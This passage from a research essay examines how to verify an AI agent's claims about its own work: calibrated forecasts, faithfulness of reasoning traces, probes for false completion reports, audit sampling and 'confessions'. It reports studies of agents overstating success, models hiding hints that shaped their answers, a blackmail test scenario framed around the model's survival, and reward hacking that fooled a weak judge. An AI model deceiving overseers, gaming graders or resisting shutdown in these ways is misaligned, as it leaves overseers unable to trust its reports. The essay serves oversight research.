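| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 965 questions | 0.186 | 0.165 with the Brier reward | 0.204 for always stating the average rate |
| Ye and colleagues | 230 events, forecast on several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 for equal probabilities |

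The last row uses a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2 and is meant for questions with several possible answers. Training helped in all three studies, but the 2025 model remained clearly worse than the betting market.

Ye and colleagues also scored forecasts from several dates against the same outcome. Training on a single date per event lowered the score only to 0.668. A developer could do the same with claim 10 by asking for a forecast before the edit, after it and after the first night. This provides more training from each outcome without increasing the number of outcomes.

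A proper score can still train a model to overstate its confidence if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose one attempt says 90%, another says 99%, and the actual chance is 90%. The 99% forecast scores better by 0.0099 if the event happens and worse by 0.1701 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the spread makes every gain and loss the same size, so the 99% forecast gets the higher average reward because it scores better nine times out of ten.

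In the 2025 study, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with this division were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without it. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the division worsened the probabilities, but the answer the model rated most likely was correct about as often.

Forecasters can also avoid penalties by not committing to an answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model propose its own answers and give each a probability. When they trained it only on a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. An agent that chooses which predictions to put in its report could similarly include only trivial ones, so the grader should choose the questions.

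The same training improved calibration on general factual and science questions, so some of the skill may carry over to an agent's work. But an agent can influence the nightly job in a way that a model can't influence who becomes prime minister of Ukraine. For example, the agent could keep the job fast by making it skip invoices. So a grader that rewards accurate forecasts about an agent's own changes must also check the quality of those changes.

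### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts about agents' own work on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the fix would pass the hidden tests. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

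| Model | Average estimate after the repair | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

OpenAI counts about 27% of the benchmark's public tasks as broken, so some of the failures may have been correct repairs. But even if the agents had solved every broken task, the success rates would rise only to about 62%, 49% and 54%.

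Estimates made before the repair were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. Confidence usually fell during a run, but by about the same amount whether or not the repair succeeded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) instead found that Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, so the direction of the change probably depends on the model and the test.

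Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. However, it lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that the search found some real faults, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

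Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to estimate, at every step of a simulated household task, how likely it was to finish. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

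The trained model also became better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail. It did not become measurably better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, though there was some improvement in the first few steps in a similar experiment with a text game. An agent with only the first skill might know that changes to date handling often cause problems without knowing whether its own edit to `parse_date` will.

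### Predicting which code changes cause harm

Companies with long incident histories can train a separate program to make such predictions. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used incident reports from Amazon's Prime Video to identify 149 code changes that had caused incidents, and compared them with 2,831 that had not. They trained a classifier on features of each change, such as how deeply its code was nested. They also showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 six examples and asked it to judge the changes.

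| Method | Harmful changes flagged | Flagged changes that were harmful | Approximate false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 78.8% | 92.6% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.9% | 15.7% | 620 |

The two methods found about the same number of harmful changes, but the language model would also have sent reviewers hundreds of safe ones. The classifier did worse on public Apache projects, where 68.9% of the changes it flagged were harmful. Its scores may also be too high, because the test does not appear to have kept later changes out of the training data. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such predictors get worse over time.

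A prediction is easier to check if it points to particular code. At Meta, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, highlighted the two blocks of each change that most influenced a risk model. In 53.85% of cases, these blocks covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage, and reviewers had to read only about a quarter of the changed lines.

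These programs assess other people's changes and predict incidents in general, so they don't test whether an agent can predict the effects of its own work. They could still give an agent a starting estimate of risk. At Prime Video, about 5% of changes led to incidents, and an agent that claims a much lower risk should have specific evidence for it.

### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

A training run may end within minutes, but the outcome of claim 10 is not known until a month later. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handled a one-day delay by storing each run and adding the reward once the outcome was known. Three small models improved over eight days of training, but on average 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the following evening, and the system discarded them. With a month's delay, the developer would probably have updated the agent many times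 before the first reward arrived.

Testing a model's predictions on old changes avoids the wait for outcomes, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's original training data. A model could then recall, rather than predict, that a public project withdrew a change because it was slow. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Over 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

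Over thirty nights, the company may also replace the server or install other updates, and these changes may affect the outcome more than the agent's work does. A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the agent says the job will probably slow down and the company responds by adding an index, the job stays fast and the grader counts the warning as an error. Prime Video's classifier is meant to flag changes for human review, so it could have the same problem. If reviewers fixed the flagged changes and Prime Video retrained the classifier on the results, the changes it had correctly flagged would count as safe. Forecasts should state what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the grader should exclude cases where someone did.

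Rare harms provide very little training signal. Suppose 1% of repairs corrupt data. An agent that always puts the risk at 0.1% has an average Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one that correctly says 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, the difference is about 0.014. That is a stronger signal, but 99 repairs in 100 still contain no example of the harm.

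### Evidence before the outcome

A proxy outcome is an earlier result that stands in for the one a forecast is about. For claim 10, a checker could use any of these:

| Proxy | How to use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Load test | Run the job on a copy with 100,000 made-up invoices | Problems caused by unusual real invoices |
| Replay of past traffic | Run the old and new versions on the last thirty nights' invoices | Invoices unlike past ones, such as those from a new supplier |
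| Staged release | Install the repair at one office and compare its running times with the others' | Slowdowns that occur only when every office uses the new version |
| Simulated time | Move the clock forward to run a year of nightly jobs in a day | Future data and software updates that the simulation leaves out |

Replay suits claim 10 well because it compares both versions on the same real work, and a grader could use it soon after the agent finishes. Simulated time is better for a fault that appears only at the end of the year. A staged release is the only one of the four that tests the job on future nights, but it takes longer and exposes one office to any harm. The company should later compare the result of any proxy with the actual running times, because an agent rewarded on replay alone could learn to make the job fast on old invoices but not on new ones.

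Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known. If an agent gives a 30% chance of a run longer than an hour in the first week but a 20% chance of one in the first month, at least one forecast is wrong, because the month includes the week. Chandak and colleagues used similar checks on questions about events up to 2028 and found that training improved two consistency measures by 44% and 19%. Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. An agent that gives a 1% chance for the first week and 2% for the first month would pass the check even if every nightly run took longer than an hour.

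## Reasoning traces and claims about the agent's own reasons

Claim 11 in the invoice report gives the agent's reason for choosing a fix: "I chose this because it was the smallest." Many models generate a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or calls a tool. A reviewer who has the trace can search it for the stated reason. Even if the reason is there, the model might have chosen the same fix without it. Developers of closed models often keep traces private, so the reviewer may have only the report.

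### Considering, believing and choosing

Suppose the agent also reported that it had considered option B, a script that rewrites the dates in the database, and that when it committed its edit, it believed the tests had passed. A trace provides different evidence for each claim.

| Claim | What a trace can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I considered option B | A passage about option B before the edit | Whether the agent might have chosen option B |
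| I believed the tests had passed | A sentence that treats the tests as passed | Whether the agent would have acted differently after a failure |
| I chose this because it was smallest | A comparison of sizes before the edit | Whether the agent would have chosen the same fix if it had been larger |

The claim "I considered option B" is the easiest to support, because most readers would count a written comparison in the trace as consideration. If the trace has no such comparison, the claim could still be true, since a model can process an option without writing about it.

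For the claim about belief, a reviewer can also use the tool-call log, which records that 212 tests passed before the agent's last edit. The reviewer can then rerun the agent from that test run, replacing the real result with a failing one. If the agent still commits the edit and reports success, the test result had little influence on what it did. This check treats a belief as something that affects behaviour, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

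### Was the fix the smallest?

Claim 11 has a factual part that someone can check without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. The edit to `parse_date` added two lines. Replacing the function's last line with this one would also make it read both kinds of date:

```
return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d" if "-" in text else "%d/%m/%Y")
```

The checker has to choose a measure of size before checking claim 11. If size means the number of lines added, the replacement is smaller and the claim is false. But the two fixes are equal in the number of changed lines, because a diff of the replacement would show one line removed and one added. Nobody can list every possible fix, so "smaller than the other fix I considered" would be much easier to check.

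An agent's stated reason can be genuine even if the factual claim in it is false. For example, an agent could have chosen its fix because it looked smallest, even though it had overlooked a one-line version.

### Changing the reason and repeating the choice

To find out whether size influenced the choice, a checker can change the size and see whether the choice changes:

1. Restore the files and the prompt from just before the choice, and offer the agent two working fixes. Fix A changes 2 lines and fix B changes 12.
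2. Run the agent 30 times and count how often it chooses A.
3. Rewrite A so that it changes 20 lines but does the same thing. Keep its description and its place in the list, and leave B alone.
4. Run the agent another 30 times and compare the counts.

If the agent chooses A 27 times before the rewrite and 6 times after, size probably influenced the choice. If it chooses A 27 times both before and after, but now says it did so for clarity, it is probably fitting its reason to the choice.

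The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also compares 30 responses with an intervention and 30 without. It first selects the cases where the intervention seems to matter, then measures the effect on new responses. Reusing the first responses would exaggerate the effect, because some cases pass the selection by chance.

Step 3 is the hardest because a longer fix may also be harder to read, so the agent may be avoiding complexity rather than length. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in an experiment on models' explanations, where changing which answer an expert recommended also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. For claim 11, the checker could repeat the test with B shortened to one line, which changes the order of sizes without making A harder to read.

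Even a clear result shows what the agent tends to do, not what happened in the original run. The test also gives the agent two fixes, whereas in the original run it had to come up with its own.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most experiments on stated reasons plant a reason instead of looking for one that occurs naturally. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

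Those models are now old, but Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, some from early 2026. He asked each question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses the same rule, since a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint.

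Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
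| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Much of that gap may arise because the keyword search would count a trace that mentions the professor only to dismiss the opinion. By Claude's judgement, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. The increase doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria were broader.

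Final answers mentioned the hint less often than traces did, at about 28.6% versus 87.5% in a keyword count. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it. Monitoring also has gaps with newer models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, both Beam and the current open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash score low on conformity, one category of the monitoring tests.

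A hint can affect a reasoning trace that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) copied the opening sentences of traces produced with a hint into prompts without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a reviewer might find no single sentence that looked wrong.

### Reasons that models mention but may not use

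A trace can also contain a reason that makes little difference to the model's decision. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which four models blackmailed someone, apparently to protect themselves. Some traces included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers removed one sentence at a time, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the decisions. Because models often repeat a deleted idea later, the researchers also looked at continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

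Removing the sentences about survival had almost no effect on the decision, while removing those that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The sentences about survival therefore did not lead to the blackmail. However, the threat to the model was still in the prompt and may have influenced the model even without those sentences.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasons to models' reasoning traces instead of removing them. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to leave out an item that the models otherwise named over 99% of the time. One reason for omitting Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and a more extreme one was hatred of humans. With an inserted reason, the item appeared in 7% to 44% of lists, depending on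 the model and the reason.

The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models disclosed the extreme reasons in 1% to 18% of their answers and the milder ones in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they often invented an explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The researchers apparently asked the question after every run, including those that had kept the item, so some rates may be too low. DeepSeek-R1's published rate for the milder reasons is 35%, but it could be as high as 63% among lists without the item.

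In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, handwritten insertions had little effect. Hao and colleagues inserted a direct decision to leave out a named item, which may influence a model more than a general doubt does. In both experiments, researchers could find out how much a written reason mattered only by changing it and comparing the results.

### Evidence from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a reasoning trace. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, well before another language model could do so from the text. On harder science questions, predictions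 from the probes and from the text improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found the same pattern when they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately.

On an easy task, the model may write about option B after it has effectively settled on option A. A two-line date fix may well be that easy. But some visible hesitation seems to be real, because passages where the model backtracked or reconsidered occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably.

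A probe can detect that an answer is already present in the activations, but it can't show why the model arrived at it. It may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

### A detector for false completion reports

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use a probe to detect agents that falsely report finishing a task. They label a run unfaithful if the report claims or implies completion that the run doesn't support. To get clear labels, they gave three open-weight models some solvable tasks and some designed to be impossible, such as summarizing a document that doesn't exist. An agent could use a substitute source as long as it disclosed this.

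The probe uses activations from the first step, the last two or three steps before the report, and the step that produces the report. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for language models that judged the same runs. It detected 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of the reports it flagged were false.

Part of the probe's accuracy may come from recognizing impossible tasks. All the false reports were about impossible tasks, whereas 63% of the accurate reports were about solvable ones. A probe that only distinguished the two kinds of task would already score about 0.82.

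The probe still worked when the agent's instructions changed, but not always when the type of task did. A probe for Qwen3-8B that was trained without web research tasks scored 0.50 on them, no better than guessing. A small set of labelled examples raised the score to 0.84. Each model also needs its own probe, which requires access to the model's activations.

Detecting false completion reports does not verify an agent's stated reasons. If the invoice agent completed its repair and then made up the reason it gave in claim 11, its report would still count as faithful under this definition.

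### Can models report on their own processing?

Introspection experiments test whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal states. The main method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is to add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The model sometimes reported noticing something unusual and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials where no concept was added.

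Lindsey also inserted words into a model's reply and measured how often it apologized for them. The model apologized less often if he had first injected the matching concept. This suggests that a model's account of what it meant to write depends partly on its activations. The published reductions are the largest across many settings, so typical effects are probably smaller.

A model might also infer an injected concept from its own earlier words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) controls for this by injecting the concept while the model processes a fixed text and stopping the injection before the question. The transcript up to the answer is then identical with and without the injection, but under some prompts the answers still contained information about the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that the report come from a representation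 of the internal state and not just translate that state into words. Its experiments support this only in a functional sense. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* discusses the simpler explanation that models detect an anomaly without distinguishing whether it is in their activations or their input.

The experiment closest to claim 11 is by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices between options such as two apartments. Each option had five attributes, and the examples always chose the one with the higher score:

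score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here *a* is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and *w* is its weight. The weights were random and never appeared in the training examples. The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it actually applied, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
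|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models provide a baseline for how accurate the reports would be if they relied on common sense alone. Because the conversations were separate, the models could not infer the weights from their own recent choices. The further training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

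A correlation of 0.75 means the reported weights account for about 56% of the variation in the actual ones, so a single report can still be badly wrong. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim the models introspect, because training on the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices. Both models are old, and an agent repairing software doesn't choose by weighing five known attributes.

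### How much a trace can support

Some researchers argue that traces are useful even if they don't match a model's computation exactly. Young attributes this position to Baker and colleagues, and summarises it as saying that a trace only needs to correlate with the behaviour a monitor is looking for. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites evidence that models have more difficulty evading a monitor when a task requires them to work in writing. If a trace includes a plan to disable a failing test, a reviewer has good reason to inspect the tests.

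The opposing argument is that the same reasoning trace can accompany answers with different causes. A model may follow a hint without mentioning it, or mention a reason that had no effect on its answer. Boppana and colleagues argue that monitors read traces as if the model were trying to inform them, which its training may not have taught it to do.

The two positions are partly about different uses of traces. A monitor that chooses which runs to inspect only needs to do better than chance, and traces are often good enough for that. Verifying claim 11 would require ruling out that the agent would have chosen the same fix regardless of size, which no trace can do by itself.

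### Rewarding reports that match the trace

A grader could reward an agent if the reason in its report also appears in its trace. This would discourage the agent from inventing reasons afterwards, but the agent writes both texts, so it could earn the reward by adding "this is the smallest fix" to the trace, whatever had led to the choice. The trace would then be written for the grader, as the report is, and reviewers could lose evidence about other problems. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their traces, because this could encourage deception.

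Other methods compare the trace with the model's behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads the trace and predicts how the first model will answer an altered question. If the trace omits a hint that influenced the answer, the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead changes training to make answers depend more on the written reasoning. It tests four methods on arithmetic problems with hints, where 75% of the hints were correct. All four made the model mention the hints more often, and one also made it much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

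A grader could apply the same principle to claim 11 by checking whether the agent's stated reason still predicts its choice when fix A is no longer the smallest.

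## What checking costs, and which checks fit into training

Checking the reason the agent gives in claim 11 would take about sixty reruns of its choice, while checking claim 1 takes one log search. The table compares what it takes to check most of the claims in the invoice report. All the times are invented figures for a medium-sized project.

| Claim | Check | Machine time | Person's time | What the check can still miss |
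|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Migration 0042 ran | Find the log entry and read its result | Under a second | None | A forged entry, if the agent can edit the log |
| 3. All 212 tests pass | Rerun them on a fresh copy | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | A test that fails only sometimes |
| 4. Invoice 118 shows in the ledger | Query the database and load the page | Seconds | 30 minutes to write the check | Any condition the check leaves out |
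| 6. No other table was changed | Compare two snapshots | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Changes that the agent made and then undid |
| 7. Every caller is updated | Trace calls and read the code | 1 hour | 4 hours | A caller that runs once a year |
| 8. The backup can be restored | Restore it to an empty database | 20 minutes | 1 hour | Problems specific to a real emergency |
| 9. The edit fixed the invoices | Test all four combinations of changes | 40 minutes | 2 hours | Causes that nobody varied |
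| 10. The nightly job will not run slower | Wait thirty nights | Almost none | 10 minutes | A slowdown in the second month |
| 11. Size was the reason | Repeat the choice 60 times | 5 hours | 2 hours | What happened in the original run |

Measured times vary just as widely. Basu's receipt checker added 12 milliseconds per answer, and Advani's word-counting classifier took about one millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a language-model judge. In the study of Python programs, building the call graphs by hand took about ten hours per project.

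These differences grow when a developer scores thousands of attempts during training. At Advani's speeds, 10,000 attempts would take ten seconds with the classifier and about 11 hours with the judge. A ten-minute test rerun for each attempt would take 69 days on one machine, though a developer can divide the work among many. Five minutes of human attention per attempt would take 833 hours, which extra machines wouldn't reduce.

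Some checks are easy to run but take a lot of work to prepare. In OverclaimBench, a script determines which files an agent touched, with no model involved. But to measure what the agents missed, Smyth and colleagues first had to list every file and line needed to identify each planted defect. They then confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. They could reuse this work across more than a thousand runs. A company that wants to know whether an agent found every defect in its own code has no such list, so it may have to repeat the whole review.

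Missed errors can also take up time and cause harm. If one report in ten led to a dispute (an invented rate), and each dispute took 12.71 minutes, the mean that Yang and colleagues recorded, a perfect check would save about 1.3 minutes per report. That is less time than a ten-minute test rerun takes, but the estimate leaves out the users' own time and any harm from errors that nobody noticed.

### The generation-verification gap

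People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. It takes much less effort to confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules than to solve one. Research on language models uses a related term, the generation-verification gap, for something more specific. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement in a model's answers when a verifier selects among them:

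gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that generates the answers, *g* is the verifier, and *J* is the average quality of a set of answers. The verifier gives each answer a score *û*, and the function *w* turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. If 60% of all answers are correct and 75% of the answers the verifier keeps are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. A verifier that keeps answers at random has a gap of zero.

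The definition doesn't include effort, so a task can be easy to check in theory and still have no gap. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles and had each model check its own solutions. Three of the four Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, while the largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved from 8.8% to 25.8% correct. On 3,610 trivia questions, even that model gained less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact when it answers usually doesn't know it when it checks either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has since studied this problem separately.

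Like the answer to a trivia question, an agent's claim about a database has to be looked up. A second model that reads only the agent's report can't tell whether invoice 118 is in the ledger, however carefully it reasons, but a query can show this at once. For such claims, giving the judge access to the records probably helps more than using a better judge.

Song and colleagues also found that the gap was wider for larger verifiers and narrower for larger generators, whose mistakes were harder to detect. A developer who keeps the same checker while the agent improves may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on answers those models had approved, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds. The study used base models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have different gaps on the same tasks.

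*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for almost the opposite quantity. It measures how far a selection method falls short of a perfect verifier, which would find a correct answer whenever the model had produced one. A large gap is desirable under Song and colleagues' definition, but here it means that the selection method often misses correct answers the model has produced.

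The Weaver method combines 33 unreliable verifiers. It converts each verifier's scores into votes and estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, using correct answers for only 1% of the questions. It then gives more weight to votes from the more accurate verifiers. The test used four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B.

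| Selection method | Accuracy | Gain over the first answer | Shortfall from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0 points | 23.5 points |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 3.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 23.5 points | 0 points |

Weaver recovered most of the wasted answers but used a lot of compute. On one set of science questions, it used 35.35 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), while the paper's other figures imply that generating the 100 answers took only about 1. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and added only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the answers. A developer could similarly use a compute-heavy check to train a lighter one, but would first have to run the heavy check on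 many similar claims.

### Auditing a random sample

If a check is too expensive to run on every claim, a grader can run it on a random sample. Suppose an agent hasn't done something and can either claim that it did or admit that it didn't. An undetected false claim gains *g*, a detected one loses *L*, and an admission gains nothing. The grader audits each claim with probability *p*, and an audit detects a false claim with probability *r*, its recall. The average reward for a false claim is then

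(1 − *pr*)*g* − *prL* = *g* − *pr*(*g* + *L*)

Lying stops paying when this is zero or less, which requires

*pr* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

With the invented values *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the right-hand side is 0.2. If the audit has recall 0.87, about the same as FaithDetector's, the grader has to audit at least 0.2/0.87, or 23%, of claims. A ten-minute check would take an average of 2.3 minutes per claim. At exactly this rate the agent would earn the same either way, so the grader should audit somewhat more often.

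| Recall of the audit | Reward for an honest admission | Minimum share of claims to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0 | Impossible, because even auditing every claim is not enough |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 11.5% |

The recall has to hold for the false claims the agent would make. An audit that catches 87% of errors on average may miss almost all errors of one kind, and training could then make that kind more common.

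The last row shows the effect of rewarding an agent for honest admissions. If an admission earns *h*, a false claim is worthwhile only if it earns more than *h* on average, instead of more than zero, so the condition becomes *pr* ≥ (*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *L*). The grader can audit half as often, but the agent now has a reason to give up early. Suppose a true report of success also earns 1, the grader deducts 0.1 per attempt to penalize long runs, and the agent would succeed 15% of the time. Without a reward for admissions, trying earns an average of 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, which is better than giving up. If an admission earns 0.5, trying earns an average of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.475, but giving up at once earns 0.5. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding admissions only on tasks they have made impossible.

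False alarms reduce the reward for telling the truth. If an audit wrongly rejects a true claim with probability *a*, the agent's average reward for that claim is *g* − *pa*(*g* + *L*). FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims, which would reduce the average reward by less than 0.03 per true claim at the 23% audit rate. With a false-alarm rate of 42%, which Dai and colleagues measured for one model that searched for altered records, the average reward would fall from 1 to about 0.52. The agent could then learn to leave true but easily misjudged claims out of its reports.

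### Rewards for admitting failure

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks of this kind, which were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network or hardware access that the model didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

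OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3, on similar tests. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In the coding test, the rate fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. In conversations representative of real use, an OpenAI monitor that reads reasoning traces flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, with an estimated precision of 81% and recall of 84%. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from it. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks.

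One kind of deception became more common in GPT-5 Thinking, which more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required it, although in many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a separate test in which Apollo Research gave models a goal and strongly emphasized it. GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests. Neither result shows that the rewards for admitting failure caused the increase.

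Tests built around known forms of deception have to change as new forms appear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the card for a later model, keeps the deception tests and adds two behaviours that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to report accurately on a long task that it could finish. The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench still often claimed to have done complete reviews when they had not.

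### Confessions

GPT-5's training changed the rewards for the model's ordinary answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a different approach, which adds a second output with its own reward. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it.

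OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misbehaviour.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting when the letters broke the instructions, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

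Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a model may cheat on a task and then admit it because confessing honestly is easier than solving the task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a denial, but it can instead show how it tricked the tests. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

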